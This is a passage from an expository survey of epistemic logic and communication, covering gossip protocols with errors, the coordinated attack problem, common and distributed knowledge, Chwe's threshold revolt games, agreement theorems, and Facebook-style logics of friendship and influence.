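People can avoid many of these calls by also telling each other about earlier calls. After the usual four calls, Anne knows that Cath is an expert and Bill knows that Dana is. If Anne and Bill now talk, they can share this and both become super experts. A call between Cath and Dana does the same for them, which makes six calls in all.

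*Simple epistemic planning* gives bounds for any level of knowledge. At level 1 everyone has every secret, at level 2 everyone knows that everyone does, and so on. On any connected graph of n people, d(2n − 3) calls are enough to reach level d. If some path visits everyone exactly once, 1 + (d + 1)(n − 2) calls are enough, so ten people can reach level 2 in 25 calls instead of 34.

People who exchange only secrets can't reach every level. Without a clock, they can never reach level 3. Cignarale and colleagues show that they can never reach level 4 even with a clock, but it is still unknown whether a clock lets them reach level 3. These limits arise because experts have no new secrets to tell one another, so their calls eventually stop being informative. A single conference call with everyone would reach every level at once.

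### When a secret arrives wrong

Cignarale and colleagues also study calls that can change a secret as it is passed on. Each secret is now a value, such as yes or no. Everyone can call everyone else, there is a clock, and everyone knows that at most one error will occur across all the calls.

Suppose Anne calls Bill and hears a value for his secret. It may be wrong, so she doesn't know the secret even if the value is right. If she calls him again and hears the same value, she can be sure, because there can't have been two errors. If she hears a different value, a third call gives her a majority. Once she has found the error, she also knows her values for all other secrets are right.

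Someone can become sure of a secret without calling its owner if they hear the same value by two independent routes. For example, suppose Anne calls Bill, Bill calls Cath, Anne calls Dana, and then Dana and Cath each call Ed. Ed hears the same value for Anne's secret from both, and notices that neither has the other's secret. If one person had told both of them Anne's secret, whichever of them heard it second would also have received the other's secret. The two values must therefore have taken separate routes, so one error can't have changed both.

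Values that come from the same call don't confirm each other. Suppose an error in the first call gives Anne the wrong value for Bill's secret. She calls Cath, Cath calls Dana, and Dana calls Anne. Anne then calls Bill twice and corrects her mistake. Everyone now has exactly one value for each secret, but Cath and Dana still have the wrong value for Bill's. Cath and Dana are experts by Cignarale and colleagues' definition, but not *correct* experts.

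If calls are fair, everyone eventually has the right values and becomes sure of them. Having the right values is not enough for stability, because a later error can still give someone two conflicting values. Someone who is sure of a value ignores a different one. The eight calls that made everyone a super expert no longer do so when an error is possible, even if none occurs, because Anne can't rule out that the last call changed Dana's secret and left Cath with a conflict.

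If each pair of four people talks twice and there is no error, everyone is sure of every secret after 12 calls. Cignarale and colleagues conclude that everyone then also knows that everyone else has the right values, but this doesn't follow from their definitions, because you can be sure of a secret without knowing whether others are. Suppose Anne makes her three calls at the start of each round. For all she knows, Cath had not talked to Bill before Anne's last call and had heard his secret only from Anne and Dana. Cath would then have to allow that both might have it from a single faulty call. If Bill called Cath after that and an error changed his value, she would be left with conflicting values for his secret, and Anne wouldn't know.

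Cignarale and colleagues expect their method to extend to at most f errors. Someone would then need f + 1 matching observations to be sure of a value, and getting them would take 2f + 1 calls in the worst case. The researchers leave the harder case, where people repeatedly pass on wrong values, for later work.

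## When does passing messages lead to common knowledge or agreement?

In the gossip problem, everyone can learn every secret without knowing that everyone else has learned them too. This matters when people will act only if they can count on others to act, because they then need to know what the others know.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class where every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. If one of them says aloud that the instructor will be late, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge because everyone heard the remark together. Telling the students one by one would not have made it common knowledge.

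### Two generals and a messenger

The coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses analysed, shows how hard it can be to close this gap. Two generals, A and B, wait on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but either would lose alone. A decides to attack at dawn and sends a messenger to tell B. The enemy may catch the messenger, so B sends back a confirmation, which may also get lost. Each general answers every message that arrives.

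| Messages that arrive | What the generals know | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A knows the plan. | B does not know the plan. |
| 1 | B knows the plan. | A does not know that B knows it. |
| 2 | A knows that B knows it. | B does not know that A knows this. |
| 3 | B knows that A knows that B knows it. | A does not know that B knows this. |

Whoever sent the latest message can't tell whether it arrived. If three messages have arrived, A can't rule out that only two did. If two have arrived, B can't rule out that only one did. If one has arrived, A can't rule out that none did, and if none has arrived, B can't rule out that there is no plan at all. These links form a chain from the actual situation to one without a plan, so the plan is not common knowledge, and a fourth message would only make the chain longer.

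Suppose the generals agree to attack if three messages arrive. A can't tell three from two, so A must also attack when only two arrive. B must then attack in that case too, or A would be alone. But B can't tell two from one, so B must also attack when only one arrives, and A must join in. By the same reasoning, they must attack if no message arrives, and even if there is no plan. Unless they are willing to attack without a plan, the only rule that never leaves a general alone is not to attack, however many messages arrive.

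Apt and colleagues note that Halpern and Moses proved this kind of impossibility both when messages may get lost and when they always arrive but with no limit on how long they take. The impossibility holds in both cases even with clocks.

The argument depends on each general refusing to attack unless certain that the other will too. If 99 messengers in 100 get through, A can send one message and attack, and B can attack if it arrives. A then has a 1% risk of attacking alone.

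### A message to the whole group

If messages arrive at once and without fail, two people can make a fact common knowledge with a single call. With three people, private calls are not enough. Suppose Anne knows p and tells Bill, then tells Cath, and then Bill and Cath discuss p. Every pair has now talked about p, but Anne doesn't know about the last call. Without that call, Bill would not know whether Anne had told Cath, so he would not know whether Cath knew p. Anne therefore doesn't know that Bill knows that Cath knows p.

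Apt and colleagues prove that no number of such calls would help. In their model of players who broadcast to groups, everyone in a group receives a message at the same time. For any set G of at least two players and any atom p:

C_G p is true if and only if somebody has broadcast p to a group that includes every member of G.

The group may be larger than G, and the sender may have learned p from somebody else. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

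- Only one player initially knows whether a given atom is true.
- Players send only atoms that they know to be true.
- There is no clock, and nobody ever has to send anything.

If all of G received the same message about p, every situation that a chain of their links can reach also contains that message, so p is true there. For the converse, suppose no message about p reached all of G. Some member of G didn't receive the last such message that reached any of them, and can't rule out that nobody sent it. We can remove that message and repeat the argument until no messages about p are left. At that point, any member who didn't start out knowing p can't rule out that it is false. As with the generals, the links form a chain to a situation where p is false.

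The theorem extends partly to compound statements. If a statement without negation is common knowledge in G, somebody must have broadcast at least one of its atoms to all of G. The converse fails, since broadcasting p doesn't make "p and q" common knowledge.

Statements with negation can be common knowledge before anyone sends a message. In the earlier example where i, j and k could communicate only by addressing all three at once, it was common knowledge among them from the start that j didn't know p.

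Common knowledge also depends on whether players can forward what they hear. If they can send only what they knew from the start, p is common knowledge between i and j as soon as i knows that j knows it, because a single message must have reached both. This no longer holds with forwarding. Suppose p travels along a line from l to k, then to j, then to i. Player i, who knows the network, then knows that k knows p. But k doesn't know whether j has passed p on to i, so p is not common knowledge between i and k.

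The theorem allows common knowledge to arise without a broadcast. In the bank example, Charlie's separate letters to Alice and Bob made his deposit common knowledge on day 12, because both recipients had a calendar and knew that Charlie would write and how long his letters could take. The four agents in a ring also reached common knowledge by reading one another in public rounds. In these cases, as with a broadcast, everyone can be sure from the same moment on that everyone has the information.

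An event that everybody can see works like a broadcast. Chwe (2003), in *Rational Ritual*, discusses the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison with cells in a circle around a central guard tower, where blinds hide the guards from the prisoners. The usual explanation is that prisoners must then behave as if somebody were always watching. Chwe adds that the blinds keep the prisoners from sharing a signal. Without blinds, if everyone could see that the guard was asleep, each prisoner would know that the others could see it too. One American prison had a tower without blinds, and its warden placed guards elsewhere as well because every prisoner could see when the guard's back was turned.

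### Common distributed knowledge

When agents share everything they know, what becomes common knowledge depends on who shares with whom. Knowing what the whole group has distributed knowledge of is therefore not enough to predict it.

Baltag and Smets illustrate this with an abstract model, which we can picture as a parcel in one of three lockers. Anne and Cath have each heard whether it is in the right-hand locker, and Bill and Dana have each heard whether it is in the left-hand one. Everyone knows which locker each person has heard about. The parcel is in the middle locker, so Anne and Cath can rule out only the right-hand locker, and Bill and Dana only the left-hand one.

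| Who shares with whom | Worlds that links still connect afterwards | Is it common knowledge among all four that the parcel is in the middle? |
|---|---|---|
| Anne with Bill, Cath with Dana | none | yes |
| Anne with Cath, Bill with Dana | left with middle, middle with right | no |

In the first row, the two pairs never talk to each other, yet all four people gain common knowledge because everyone knows that each pair has enough information to find the parcel, wherever it is. In the second row, nobody learns anything. The four people start with the same distributed knowledge and the same common knowledge in both cases, so we can't predict the difference from either.

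Baltag and Smets therefore use common distributed knowledge, which applies to a family 𝓑 of groups. Its relation is

~^𝓑 = ( ⋃_{B ∈ 𝓑} ⋂_{b ∈ B} ~_b )*

For each group B, the intersection ⋂ keeps the links that all its members share. The union ⋃ collects these links from all the groups, and the star allows chains of any length. Cd_𝓑 φ, read as "φ is common distributed knowledge among the groups in 𝓑", is true if φ is true in every world that such a chain can reach. This means that each group has distributed knowledge of φ, each has distributed knowledge that every group does, and so on.

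This is ordinary distributed knowledge if 𝓑 contains just one group, and ordinary common knowledge if every group in 𝓑 has just one member.

The new notion gives the law that was missing for reading maps:

[α]C_B φ ↔ Cd_{α(b) : b ∈ B} [α]φ

As before, α(b) is the set of agents whose information b reads in the event α. Common knowledge in B depends on chains formed by the links that remain after the event, and the family of source sets describes exactly these chains. In the first row of the table, the family consists of two sets, one containing Anne and Bill and the other containing Cath and Dana.

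Even if each group has distributed knowledge of a fact, sharing it within the groups may not make it common knowledge among everyone. Suppose Anne and Bill are unsure whether anybody told Dana about the left-hand locker, although somebody did. Both pairs can still find the parcel by sharing what they know. But Anne and Bill can't be sure that Cath and Dana have found it, so its location doesn't become common knowledge among the four.

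Shi's 2025 logic lets one intersect and chain relations in any order, any number of times. Here a·b is the intersection of a's and b's relations, and a+b stands for chains of links from a and b. The term a·(b+c) describes what follows from a's knowledge together with what b and c commonly know, while (a·b)+(a·c) describes common distributed knowledge between two groups, a with b and a with c. Any chain of links for (a·b)+(a·c) is both a chain of b's and c's links and a chain of a's links, which a single link of a's can replace. So whatever holds throughout the worlds that a·(b+c) reaches also holds throughout those that (a·b)+(a·c) reaches. This is the general principle behind Shi's card game.

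The same logic covers agents who read one another in secret. Shi gives a law that predicts common knowledge after such events, although Baltag and Smets stated that no such law exists, even with their new operator. An agent who is unsure which event happened has links between the possible events even if the world stays the same. A chain can therefore move from one event to another and use the links that remain after any of them.

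### A revolt among four people

In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Chwe (1999) uses a game to study what people need to know before they act together. Each person has a threshold and revolts only if certain that at least that many people, themselves included, will revolt. People know their own and their friends' thresholds, and which of their friends are friends with each other.

Suppose four people all have a threshold of three. They may have either of these networks of friends:

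```
      Square                     Kite

  Anne ---- Bill            Anne ---- Bill
   |         |                 \      /
   |         |                  \    /
  Dana ---- Cath                 Cath ---- Dana
```

In the square, Anne knows that she, Bill and Dana all have a threshold of three, so she knows that enough people are willing. But she doesn't know Cath's threshold. If it were five, Cath would never revolt, because there are only four people. Bill would know this, and since he doesn't know Dana's threshold, he couldn't be sure that two others would join him, so he would stay at home. Anne can't count on Bill, and for the same reason she can't count on Dana. Everyone else reasons in the same way, so nobody revolts.

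In the kite, Anne, Bill and Cath know one another's thresholds and know that they all do, so the three of them can revolt. Dana knows only Cath's threshold, so she stays at home. The two networks have the same number of links, and Anne and Bill have two friends each in both, but only in the kite do their friends know each other.

Chwe assumes that if several outcomes are stable, the one with the most people revolting will happen. Without this assumption, common knowledge would make the revolt possible but not inevitable, since everyone staying at home is also stable.

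If information travels one link further in each period, everyone in the square knows all four thresholds after two periods, and everyone revolts. More generally, suppose everyone has the same threshold θ. A person revolts at time t if and only if the people within t links of that person include θ people who are all within t links of one another.

This condition helps to explain why close friendships might matter for protest. Weak links, between acquaintances, usually spread news more widely than close links, between friends whose other friends tend to know each other already. Yet among volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer civil rights campaign in Mississippi, taking part was correlated with having a close link to another potential participant, but not with having a weak one. Chwe argues that close friends are better at creating common knowledge locally. In Chwe's simulations, close links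 were better for revolt when thresholds were low, but weak links were better when thresholds were high.

In the Freedom Summer data, the effect of close ties on participation disappears when researchers also account for which organisations people belonged to. Chwe suggests that close ties and organisational membership may both indicate that someone belongs to a group whose willingness to take part is common knowledge, and proposes asking participants whether their friends who took part knew each other. Without such data, the evidence is also consistent with friends and organisations simply persuading people to take part.

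### The revolt in logic

Ruan and Thielscher prove the difference between the two networks in *A Logic for Knowledge Flow in Social Networks*. A model in their logic consists of possible worlds and a network of who follows whom. When an agent posts a message, all the agent's followers learn that the message is true. Others don't learn what the message was, although everyone knows the network. If everyone follows the agent, a post has the same effect as a public announcement.

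In the revolt example, a world assigns a threshold to each of the four people. Ruan and Thielscher count only the other people who must revolt, so a threshold of two in their paper corresponds to a threshold of three in Chwe's. Thresholds range from zero to four, which gives 5⁴ = 625 worlds. At first, each person knows only their own threshold. Then all four post their thresholds.

In the kite, the three mutual friends then have common knowledge of one another's thresholds. In the square, everyone knows that at least three people are willing, but each person knows this about a different three. No three people in the square can have common knowledge of their thresholds, because any three include two who sit opposite each other and don't know each other's thresholds.

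The logic proves what the people know but doesn't represent their decisions. Ruan and Thielscher explain in ordinary words why this knowledge leads to a revolt in one network and not in the other.

### Who needs to hear from whom

In the kite, three of the four people revolt. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) shows which links would bring in all four in a version of the game where everyone knows the thresholds but not who is willing to take part at all. The lecture notes *Play on networks 3* (2005) define the terms. A network is sufficient if, whatever probabilities people start with, there is an equilibrium in which everyone acts when everyone is willing. A sufficient network is minimal if removing any link would make it insufficient.

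Every minimal sufficient network consists of cliques, groups whose members can all read one another. The cliques form one or more chains. The people in the first clique of a chain read only one another, and those in each later clique also read everyone in the earlier ones. Chwe interprets the cliques as stages, from initial adopters to late adopters. The network creates common knowledge within each stage and lets the people in it know about the earlier stages.

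| Thresholds | First clique | The others |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | the two people with threshold 2 | The two people with threshold 4 read each other and the first clique. |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | any three people | The fourth person reads all three. |

In the first row, the people with threshold 2 can act once they know that both are willing. The other two know that the first pair will act, and each knows that the other is willing. This takes eight one-way links, compared with 12 if everyone could read everyone else.

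In the second row, nobody has to read the fourth person. That person can act without their willingness being common knowledge, because the other three will act anyway. Coordinated action therefore doesn't require common knowledge among everyone who takes part. Another minimal network for the same four people has two overlapping cliques of three, leaving only one pair unconnected.

The fourth person has to read three people even though only two others need to act, because Anne and Bill could both be willing and still stay at home if Cath was not. De Jaegher (2009), in *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game*, shows that this requirement can make people more cautious than their own thresholds require. If three people with threshold 3 form the first clique, a person with threshold 2 who reads them must check that all three are willing, and so behaves like somebody with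 threshold 4.

De Jaegher also shows that most populations have many minimal sufficient networks, so people must also coordinate on which network to use. One design works for every population. If the highest threshold is t, any t people form a core and read one another, and everyone else reads the whole core. With ten people and a highest threshold of 4, this takes 36 one-way links, compared with 90 if everyone reads everyone. Nobody needs to know the others' thresholds, apart from the highest, but this design may need more links than one made for a particular population.

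All these results require certainty or cover every possible set of prior beliefs. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies agents who receive noisy signals and want to coordinate with their neighbours only if conditions are favourable. Before acting, each agent learns the signals of everyone within distance r. As r grows, every agent learns whether conditions are favourable, but this doesn't guarantee coordination, even though the agents don't require certainty. On a line, only the safe action survives in equilibrium, but on a two-dimensional grid agents achieve a form of common learning, because neighbours' observations differ by many signals.

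### Agreeing on a probability

People can agree on the probability of an event without sharing all their information about it. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann considered two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. He proved that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, the two probabilities must be equal.

Suppose it is common knowledge that Anne's probability for the event is a and Bill's is b. Anne's cells partition the set of worlds that chains of Anne's and Bill's links can reach from the actual one. The event has probability a in each of these cells, so it has probability a in the whole set. By the same argument for Bill's cells, it has probability b in the whole set, so a equals b.

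Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how the probabilities become common knowledge. Parikh and Krasucki (1990), in *Communication, Consensus, and Knowledge*, showed that private messages can lead a group to agreement. At each step, one agent tells another the current value of some function f, such as the probability of an event. Everyone knows the schedule of messages in advance, and every message arrives. The agents eventually all have the same value if four conditions hold:

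- There are finitely many possible worlds.
- All agents use the same function f, which gives a number for any set of worlds an agent may consider possible.
- The graph that has an edge wherever one agent hears from another infinitely often is strongly connected.
- The function f is convex. For any two non-empty sets of worlds A and B with no world in common, there is a number α strictly between 0 and 1 such that f(A ∪ B) = αf(A) + (1 − α)f(B).

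Probability satisfies the convexity condition if every world starts with positive probability. For example, if rain has probability 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, and A is twice as likely as B, then rain has probability ⅔ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.4 in the two together.

The theorem follows in five steps:

1. Each message can only help its recipient exclude worlds. There are finitely many worlds, so at some point messages stop conveying anything new. If Bill keeps hearing from Anne, he then knows her value before she tells him.
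2. Let m be the highest value that any agent now has in any world, and suppose Anne has it. The worlds where her value is m make up whole cells of hers. By convexity, the value of f for all these worlds together is also m.
3. Since Bill knows Anne's value, the same worlds also make up whole cells of his. So m is a weighted average of his values in those cells. None of them is higher than m, and every weight is positive, so all of them equal m.
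4. Bill therefore has value m wherever Anne does. The same goes for whoever keeps hearing from Bill, and so on. Since the graph is strongly connected, the argument eventually returns to Anne. All agents therefore have value m in exactly the same worlds.
5. Set these worlds aside and repeat the argument with the next-highest value.

The agreed value is also common knowledge, because all agents have the same value in every world. No one has to message the whole group, since everyone knows the schedule and knows that messages arrive.

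The graph needs to be strongly connected because agents who never hear from others have no reason to change their minds. If Bill has seen a coin land heads and Anne has not, she will keep assigning heads a probability of one half unless he tells her something.

Convexity rules out functions whose only values are "yes" (1) and "no" (0). If a function gives 0 for A and 1 for B, convexity requires it to give a value between 0 and 1 for A and B combined. A weaker condition requires only that if two mutually exclusive cases call for the same decision, the decision stays the same when an agent doesn't know which of them applies. Parikh and Krasucki showed that this condition doesn't guarantee agreement among three or more agents.

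The original story about p and q shows how announcing probabilities can transmit information. Suppose its four worlds are equally likely, world 1 is actual, and Anne and Bill take turns announcing their probability for q.

| Announcement | Worlds Anne considers possible afterwards | Worlds Bill considers possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Anne: ½ | 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4 |
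| Bill: ⅔ | 1 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Anne: 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bill: 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bill learns nothing from Anne's first announcement, because she would have said ½ in any world. Anne learns from Bill's ⅔ that world 2 is not the actual one, because he would have said 0 there. Bill then learns from her second announcement that p is true. They end up agreeing and have also pooled everything they know.

### Agreement without pooling

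Agents can also agree while their most useful information stays private. Suppose Anne and Bill each toss a fair coin and see only their own. They take turns announcing the probability that the coins match.

If Anne sees heads, the coins match when Bill's shows heads, which has probability ½. If she sees tails, they match when his shows tails, also with probability ½. So she says ½ either way, and Bill learns nothing about her coin. He says ½ for the same reason, and she learns nothing about his. They can repeat this forever without either learning anything.

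All of Parikh and Krasucki's conditions hold. Anne and Bill agree from the start, and this is common knowledge. Yet they have distributed knowledge of whether the coins match, and either could let the other work it out by saying "heads" or "tails".

In the earlier example with two coins, Anne and Bill had no words for heads and tails. Here their vocabulary is unrestricted, but they exchange only probabilities, which are the same in all four worlds.

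A small change to one coin would be enough for Anne and Bill to learn how both coins landed. Suppose both know that Bill's coin lands heads 60% of the time. Anne now says 0.6 if she sees heads and 0.4 if she sees tails, so Bill can work out how her coin landed and whether the two match. He then says 1 if they match or 0 if they don't, so Anne knows too.

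## How do models of social relations describe what a group knows?

In Chwe's revolt, friendship mattered because friends knew one another's thresholds. People often use social ties in this way to infer what others know. If you tell a colleague a secret, you may expect the colleague's partner to know it before long, without knowing when or how the two will discuss it. In *Logic in the Community*, Seligman, Liu and Girard (2011) proposed a logic for such reasoning, in which the basic links between agents are social relations rather than message channels. They call the logic Facebook logic because their first example is friendship on Facebook. They developed it further in *Facebook and the epistemic logic of friendship* (2013).

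### "I" and "my friends"

This logic adds a friendship relation, which may differ from world to world, to the usual possible worlds and indistinguishability relations. Friendship is mutual, nobody is their own friend, and a friend's friend need not be a friend.

Formulas are true or false of an agent in a world. "I am in danger" can be true of Anne and false of Bill in the same world, because "I" refers to a different person. There are two main operators:

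- Kφ, "I know that φ", is true of agent a in world w if φ is true of a in every world that ~a links to w.
- Fφ, "all my friends are such that φ", is true of a in w if φ is true in w of everyone who is a's friend there.

K moves to other worlds and stays with the same agent, while F moves to other agents and stays in the same world. The order of K and F therefore matters. If p is "I am in danger", KFp means "I know that all my friends are in danger", and FKp means "each of my friends knows that he or she is in danger".

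⟨F⟩φ means "I have a friend of whom φ is true". So ⟨F⟩Kp means that I have a friend who knows that *the friend* is in danger. To express that I have a friend who knows that *I* am in danger, the logic has to keep track of the original speaker. It does this with names for agents and an operator @n, which means "it is true of n that".

### Access to information

Let p now be a ground formula, so that it doesn't matter who is speaking. Seligman and colleagues describe how close an agent is to the information that p with a sequence of formulas:

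- Kp: I know p.
- ⟨F⟩Kp: I have a friend who knows p.
- ⟨F⟩⟨F⟩Kp: I have a friend who has a friend who knows p.
- ⟨F\*⟩Kp: a chain of friendships, of any length, connects me to someone who knows p.

Suppose Anne is friends with Bill, Bill with Cath, and Cath with Dana, and only Dana knows p. Then Cath has access to p in one step, Bill in two and Anne in three, and ⟨F\*⟩Kp is true of all of them. The number of steps is the length of the shortest chain, since longer chains can double back. For example, Dana has a friend, Cath, who has a friend who knows p, but that friend is Dana herself.

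None of these formulas represents a message. Seligman and colleagues admit that knowledge spreads only if people communicate, and that having access to p doesn't guarantee learning it. But real communication is enormously complex, and they see no need to include all the ways it can fail in the logic. As a first approximation, one can reason directly about who has access to what.

They present this as an account of distributed knowledge, but it differs from the standard definition. Suppose Anne, Bill and Cath from the original story about p and q are all friends. Anne and Bill have distributed knowledge of q, but ⟨F\*⟩Kq is false of all three, because no one at the end of any chain knows q. The converse does hold. If a chain connects me to someone who knows p, then everyone in my network has distributed knowledge of p. Access is therefore the more demanding notion, since somebody must already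 have the knowledge and what different people know isn't combined.

It also gives everybody access to everything that anybody knows, including secrets, if friendships connect the whole group. People then differ only in how many steps away that knowledge is.

People may not know what information they could get from their friends. If I know that a friend knows p, I already know p myself and don't need to ask. It is more useful to know that I have a friend who knows *whether* p is true, written K⟨F⟩(Kp ∨ K¬p). Even then I may not know whom to ask, since the friend could be Bill in one possible world and Cath in another.

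### Telling one's friends

The 2011 paper also has an operator for what is true after I announce something to my friends. The announcement removes every link in my friends' relations except those where what I said is true of me at both ends. It leaves everyone else's relation unchanged. If n tells her friends "I am in danger", they all then know that she is.

The word "I" complicates the usual laws for announcements. To work out what will be true of Bill after Anne announces "I am in danger", one would normally switch to Bill's point of view first and then apply the announcement. But "I" would then refer to Bill, which makes it a different message that may be false. Seligman and colleagues solve this by including the speaker's name in the announcement operator.

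Their main example in 2013 is a spy network. Bella is friends with Charlie and with Erik, who are not friends with each other. Erik is a spy and the others are not. Bella knows that Charlie isn't a spy, but she doesn't know whether Erik is, and Charlie doesn't know whether Bella or Erik is a spy. The police are about to interrogate all spies and their friends, so a person is in danger if they are a spy or have a friend who is. Three worlds are enough to model this.

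| World | Who is a spy | Who is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | Erik | Bella, Erik |
| 2 | nobody | nobody |
| 3 | Bella | Bella, Charlie, Erik |

Just before the interrogations, each agent receives a message that reveals whether that agent is in danger. This removes an agent's link between two worlds if the agent is in danger in one and safe in the other.

| Agent | Worlds the agent can't tell apart before | Worlds the agent can't tell apart after |
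|---|---|---|
| Bella | {1, 2} and {3} | {1}, {2} and {3} |
| Charlie | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2} and {3} |
| Erik | {1} and {2, 3} | {1}, {2} and {3} |

Before the message, Bella doesn't know that she is in danger. Charlie doesn't know that he is safe, although Bella knows it. Afterwards, Bella knows that she is in danger. She can infer that Erik is a spy, because she knows that neither she nor Charlie is one. Charlie learns that he is safe and that Bella isn't a spy. He still can't tell whether Erik is one, so he doesn't know that Bella is in danger.

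The example also shows that KF and FK are independent. Erik and Charlie each have only one friend, Bella. Before the message, Erik knows that all his friends are in danger, but Bella doesn't know that she is. After the message, Bella knows that she is in danger, but Charlie doesn't know that she is.

The logic can also select recipients by their social ties. If the message goes only to Bella's friends, Charlie and Erik learn whether they are in danger, and Bella's relation stays the same. But everyone can see that the message was sent, so Bella now knows that Charlie knows he is safe.

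The effect of a message also depends on whom it is about. Telling one person "you are in danger" is equivalent to telling them that the person with their name is in danger. With several recipients, the wording makes a difference. If Anne tells each of her friends "you are in danger", her friend Bill learns only about himself. If she tells them "all my friends are in danger", he also learns about anyone else he knows to be her friend. Anyone can truthfully tell all their friends "you are my friend", because the message goes only to friends, but the recipients may still learn something from it.

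### When friendships are uncertain or change

Friendship can differ from world to world, so agents may not know who is friends with whom. In another example from Seligman and colleagues, Roger is cheating on his wife, Mona. Peggy knows about the affair, and Roger knows that she does. Peggy is a gossip who will tell all her friends, including Mona, but Roger doesn't know whether Mona and Peggy are friends.

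When Peggy tells her friends about the affair, Roger's wife, Mona, learns of it. Roger considers two worlds possible, one where Peggy and Mona are friends and one where they are not. Mona learns of the affair only in the first. So Roger knows that Mona has found out if and only if she is Peggy's friend, but because he doesn't know whether they are friends, he doesn't know whether she has found out.

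Roger would like to ask Peggy without Mona noticing. If Mona saw Peggy tell him that the two women are friends, Mona would realise that he knew she had found out. The 2013 logic therefore has private announcements, after which outsiders can't tell whether anything was said. Even a private announcement affects what Mona knows. She used to know that Roger didn't know about her friendship with Peggy, and now she can't be sure. Balbiani and colleagues' unnoticed meetings had the same effect on Anne.

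Alternatively, Roger could try to end the friendship with a smear campaign before Peggy talks. The operator for deleting a friendship removes it in every world, so everyone in the model knows that it has ended. If the campaign succeeds, Roger can therefore be sure that Peggy's gossip no longer reaches Mona. Adding a friend works more like a request on Facebook. Anne asks Bill whether he wants to be friends, and they become friends only if he says yes. If he says no, the network stays the same, but Anne learns that he doesn't want to be friends.

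Uncertainty about friendships also affects common knowledge, because a group described as "Peggy's friends" may have different members in different worlds. Suppose Peggy's only friends are Mona and Nancy, but Mona isn't sure that Nancy is one. Everybody can see that Peggy has told all her friends about the affair. The affair is then common knowledge among *Peggy's friends*, since in every relevant world whoever is her friend has heard about it, but it isn't common knowledge between *Mona and Nancy*, because Mona doesn't know that Nancy has heard. Mona and Nancy might also have common knowledge of the affair without it being common knowledge among Peggy's friends, if they think that Peggy has a third friend who hasn't heard about it.

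### Adopting what one's friends believe

In all these examples, friends pass on things they know. A second family of models uses the same networks for social influence, where people adopt an opinion or a behaviour because their friends have it. Christoff (2016), in *Dynamic Logics of Networks*, describes a rule of this kind by Seligman, Girard and Liu. Each person believes a statement, disbelieves it or is undecided, and everyone updates at the same time:

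- If all your friends believe the statement, you come to believe it.
- If only some of them believe it and none disbelieves it, you stop disbelieving it and become undecided, but otherwise stay as you are.
- The same applies with belief and disbelief exchanged. In all other cases, you don't change your mind.

If two friends disagree about a statement, each adopts the other's opinion, and they go on swapping forever. In a group of three mutual friends, opinions always settle. If two of them believe the statement and the third disbelieves it, the third comes to believe it and the other two keep their opinion.

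The rule doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. If the third friend was right, the group has lost its only correct belief. This can't happen when agents share what they *know*, because sharing knowledge only helps them rule out more worlds.

A group can go wrong even if its members reason well. Suppose people guess the answer to a question one after another. Each has a private clue that is usually right, and hears all the earlier guesses. If the first two clues are misleading, the third person may reasonably trust the two matching guesses over a single clue, and so may everyone after that. Their guesses then reveal nothing about their own clues, and everyone can be wrong even though the clues together point to the right answer. Christoff models such informational cascades in logic and concludes that even agents who can reason about one another's reasoning without limit can't escape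 them. The clues only make an answer probable, so the group doesn't have distributed knowledge of it in the strict sense. But the failure is similar, because people hear one another's conclusions and not the evidence behind them.

### Thresholds

Many later logics use a numerical threshold. In the version by Baccini and Christoff (2023), in *Comparing Social Network Dynamic Operators*, agent a adopts a feature f, such as an opinion or a habit, if

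|N_f(a)| / |N(a)| ≥ τ

where N(a) is the set of agents who influence a, N_f(a) is the set of those who already have f, and τ is the threshold. Agents who have a feature keep it. Chwe's rebels also had thresholds, but they acted only if certain that enough others *would* act, whereas these agents respond to what others have already done.

Suppose Anne, Bill, Cath and Dana are friends in a line, the threshold is ½, and Anne takes up cycling. Half of Bill's friends now cycle, so he starts too, then Cath does, and finally Dana. Next, take two groups of three mutual friends, with a single friendship between Cath in the first group and Dana in the second. If Anne and Bill cycle, Cath joins them, but Dana doesn't, because only one of her three friends cycles, and so nobody in the second group starts.

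In general, a feature spreads to everyone unless the people without it include a group whose members all have more than 1 − τ of their friends inside the group. Nobody in such a group can be the first to adopt the feature, since less than τ of their friends are outside. Conversely, if the spread stops early, the people it hasn't reached form such a group. (Christoff's summary of this result also counts groups whose members have exactly 1 − τ of their friends inside, but these don't always stop the spread. In the line, Bill, Cath and Dana are such a group when Anne starts cycling.)

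The threshold model doesn't require agents to know anything. *Dynamic Epistemic Logics of Diffusion and Prediction in Social Networks* (Baltag, Christoff and colleagues, 2019) adds knowledge to it. According to *Temporal Logic for Social Networks* (2021), agents in this version must have enough information about their neighbours' behaviour before they adopt it. In the line, Bill wouldn't start cycling if he couldn't see what Anne was doing. More knowledge can also speed up the spread, because agents can anticipate what their friends will do. Christoff shows that if the network and everyone's behaviour are common knowledge, the behaviour finishes spreading in a single step. Bill, Cath and Dana would all work out that they were going to cycle eventually, and would start at once.

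Agents can also learn by observing how people influence each other. In another of Christoff's models, people have a private opinion and may express a different one under pressure from their friends. If everyone knows how this pressure works, they can sometimes infer a person's private opinion from changes in the opinion that person expresses. Without such inferences, a group can get stuck in pluralistic ignorance, in which all its members wrongly believe that the others disagree with them. Christoff finds that this state is stable if undisturbed, but that one person behaving differently may be enough to end it.

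In *Multi-agent Topological Models for Evidence Diffusion*, Zotescu (2024) models pieces of evidence, rather than opinions, spreading by thresholds. The agents have defeasible knowledge, which further evidence can undermine. Both individual and distributed knowledge of this kind are easily lost as evidence spreads, but the evidence distributed across the group is highly robust. A group can therefore lose knowledge while keeping all its evidence.

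### Recent work

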